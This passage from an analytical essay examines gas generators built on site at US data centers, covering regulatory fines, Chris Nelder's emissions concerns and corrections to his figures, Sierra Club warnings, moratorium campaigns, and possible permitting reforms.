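Actual penalties can be far smaller. Fowlie reports that New Jersey recently fined the data center company DataOne $1.1 million after satellite images revealed 62 gas generators the size of truck trailers. A site earning $10 billion a year would make that much in about an hour. DataOne's revenue is presumably lower, but a fine that size is unlikely to change a company's plans.

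The argument depends on how much of a company's gain from getting there first comes at its rivals' expense, which nobody knows. New technologies are often worth much more to their users than the users pay for them. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, having it six months earlier could be worth more to the public than to the company that sells it. Supporters of the race with China would add that it matters which country wins. But Fowlie notes that some leading AI labs have called for a slower race, which makes it harder to argue that every month saved benefits society.

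### Calls to slow or stop construction

Chris Nelder, an energy writer and podcaster, asks in *TT#15* (28 August 2026) whether the benefits of AI justify decades of additional emissions. He thinks the public should settle that question before companies build much more gas power. He is especially worried about plants behind the meter, where utility regulators generally have no jurisdiction. Campaigners have spent years persuading regulators to consider a solar farm in place of one more gas plant, and Nelder complains that a technology company can now build several gas plants without asking those regulators.

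Nelder acknowledges that many proposals are duplicates or "phantom projects". He also thinks the count could be too low, because some of the gas plants planned for the grid will probably supply data centers.

Some of Nelder's figures need correction. He scales up Day and Chediak's estimate from 126 GW to 189 GW and gets 447 million tonnes a year, but the correct result is 477 million, so his figure is probably a typo. The 189 GW also includes plants that are not on site. And he takes the Environmental Integrity Project's 662 million tons to be 45% of power sector emissions, when it is about 40% after conversion from short tons. These corrections don't affect his main question, which would be just as reasonable if the emissions were half as high.

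Shortly before BloombergNEF's report, the Sierra Club, a large US environmental group, gave a starker warning that US data centers could emit as much carbon dioxide as Mexico by 2030 and undo 15 years of climate progress, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*. Mexico emits almost 500 million tonnes a year, well above what the International Energy Agency expects from data centers worldwide in 2035, so the warning is best read as a worst case.

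Other groups have asked for pauses. In October, Beyond Fossil Fuels announced in *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) that communities across Europe would protest on 6 and 7 November and call for an immediate moratorium on large data centers. In the United States, EconoTimes reported on 11 November that Veterans for Public Lands wants the Interior Department to pause projects on federal land and the new Congress to advance a moratorium in its first 100 days.

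The US government acknowledges the opposition to data centers but intends to keep building them. US Energy Secretary Wright told an Amazon Web Services conference around the start of July that "there's nothing wrong" with critics of data centers and that he hoped to win their "hearts and minds" (Combs, 2026, *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*).

A moratorium would prevent new on-site gas plants wherever it applied, which queue reform cannot guarantee. But it would also stop data centers that planned to use a clean grid, and some developers would move to places without a moratorium. If the concern is emissions, a state could instead refuse permits for on-site gas plants unless the developer has a date for connecting to the grid and accepts a limit on the plant's running hours after that. It could also give utility regulators authority over large private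 plants, which would address Nelder's complaint. Those measures would not be enough for people who doubt that AI is worth the noise, water use and higher bills.
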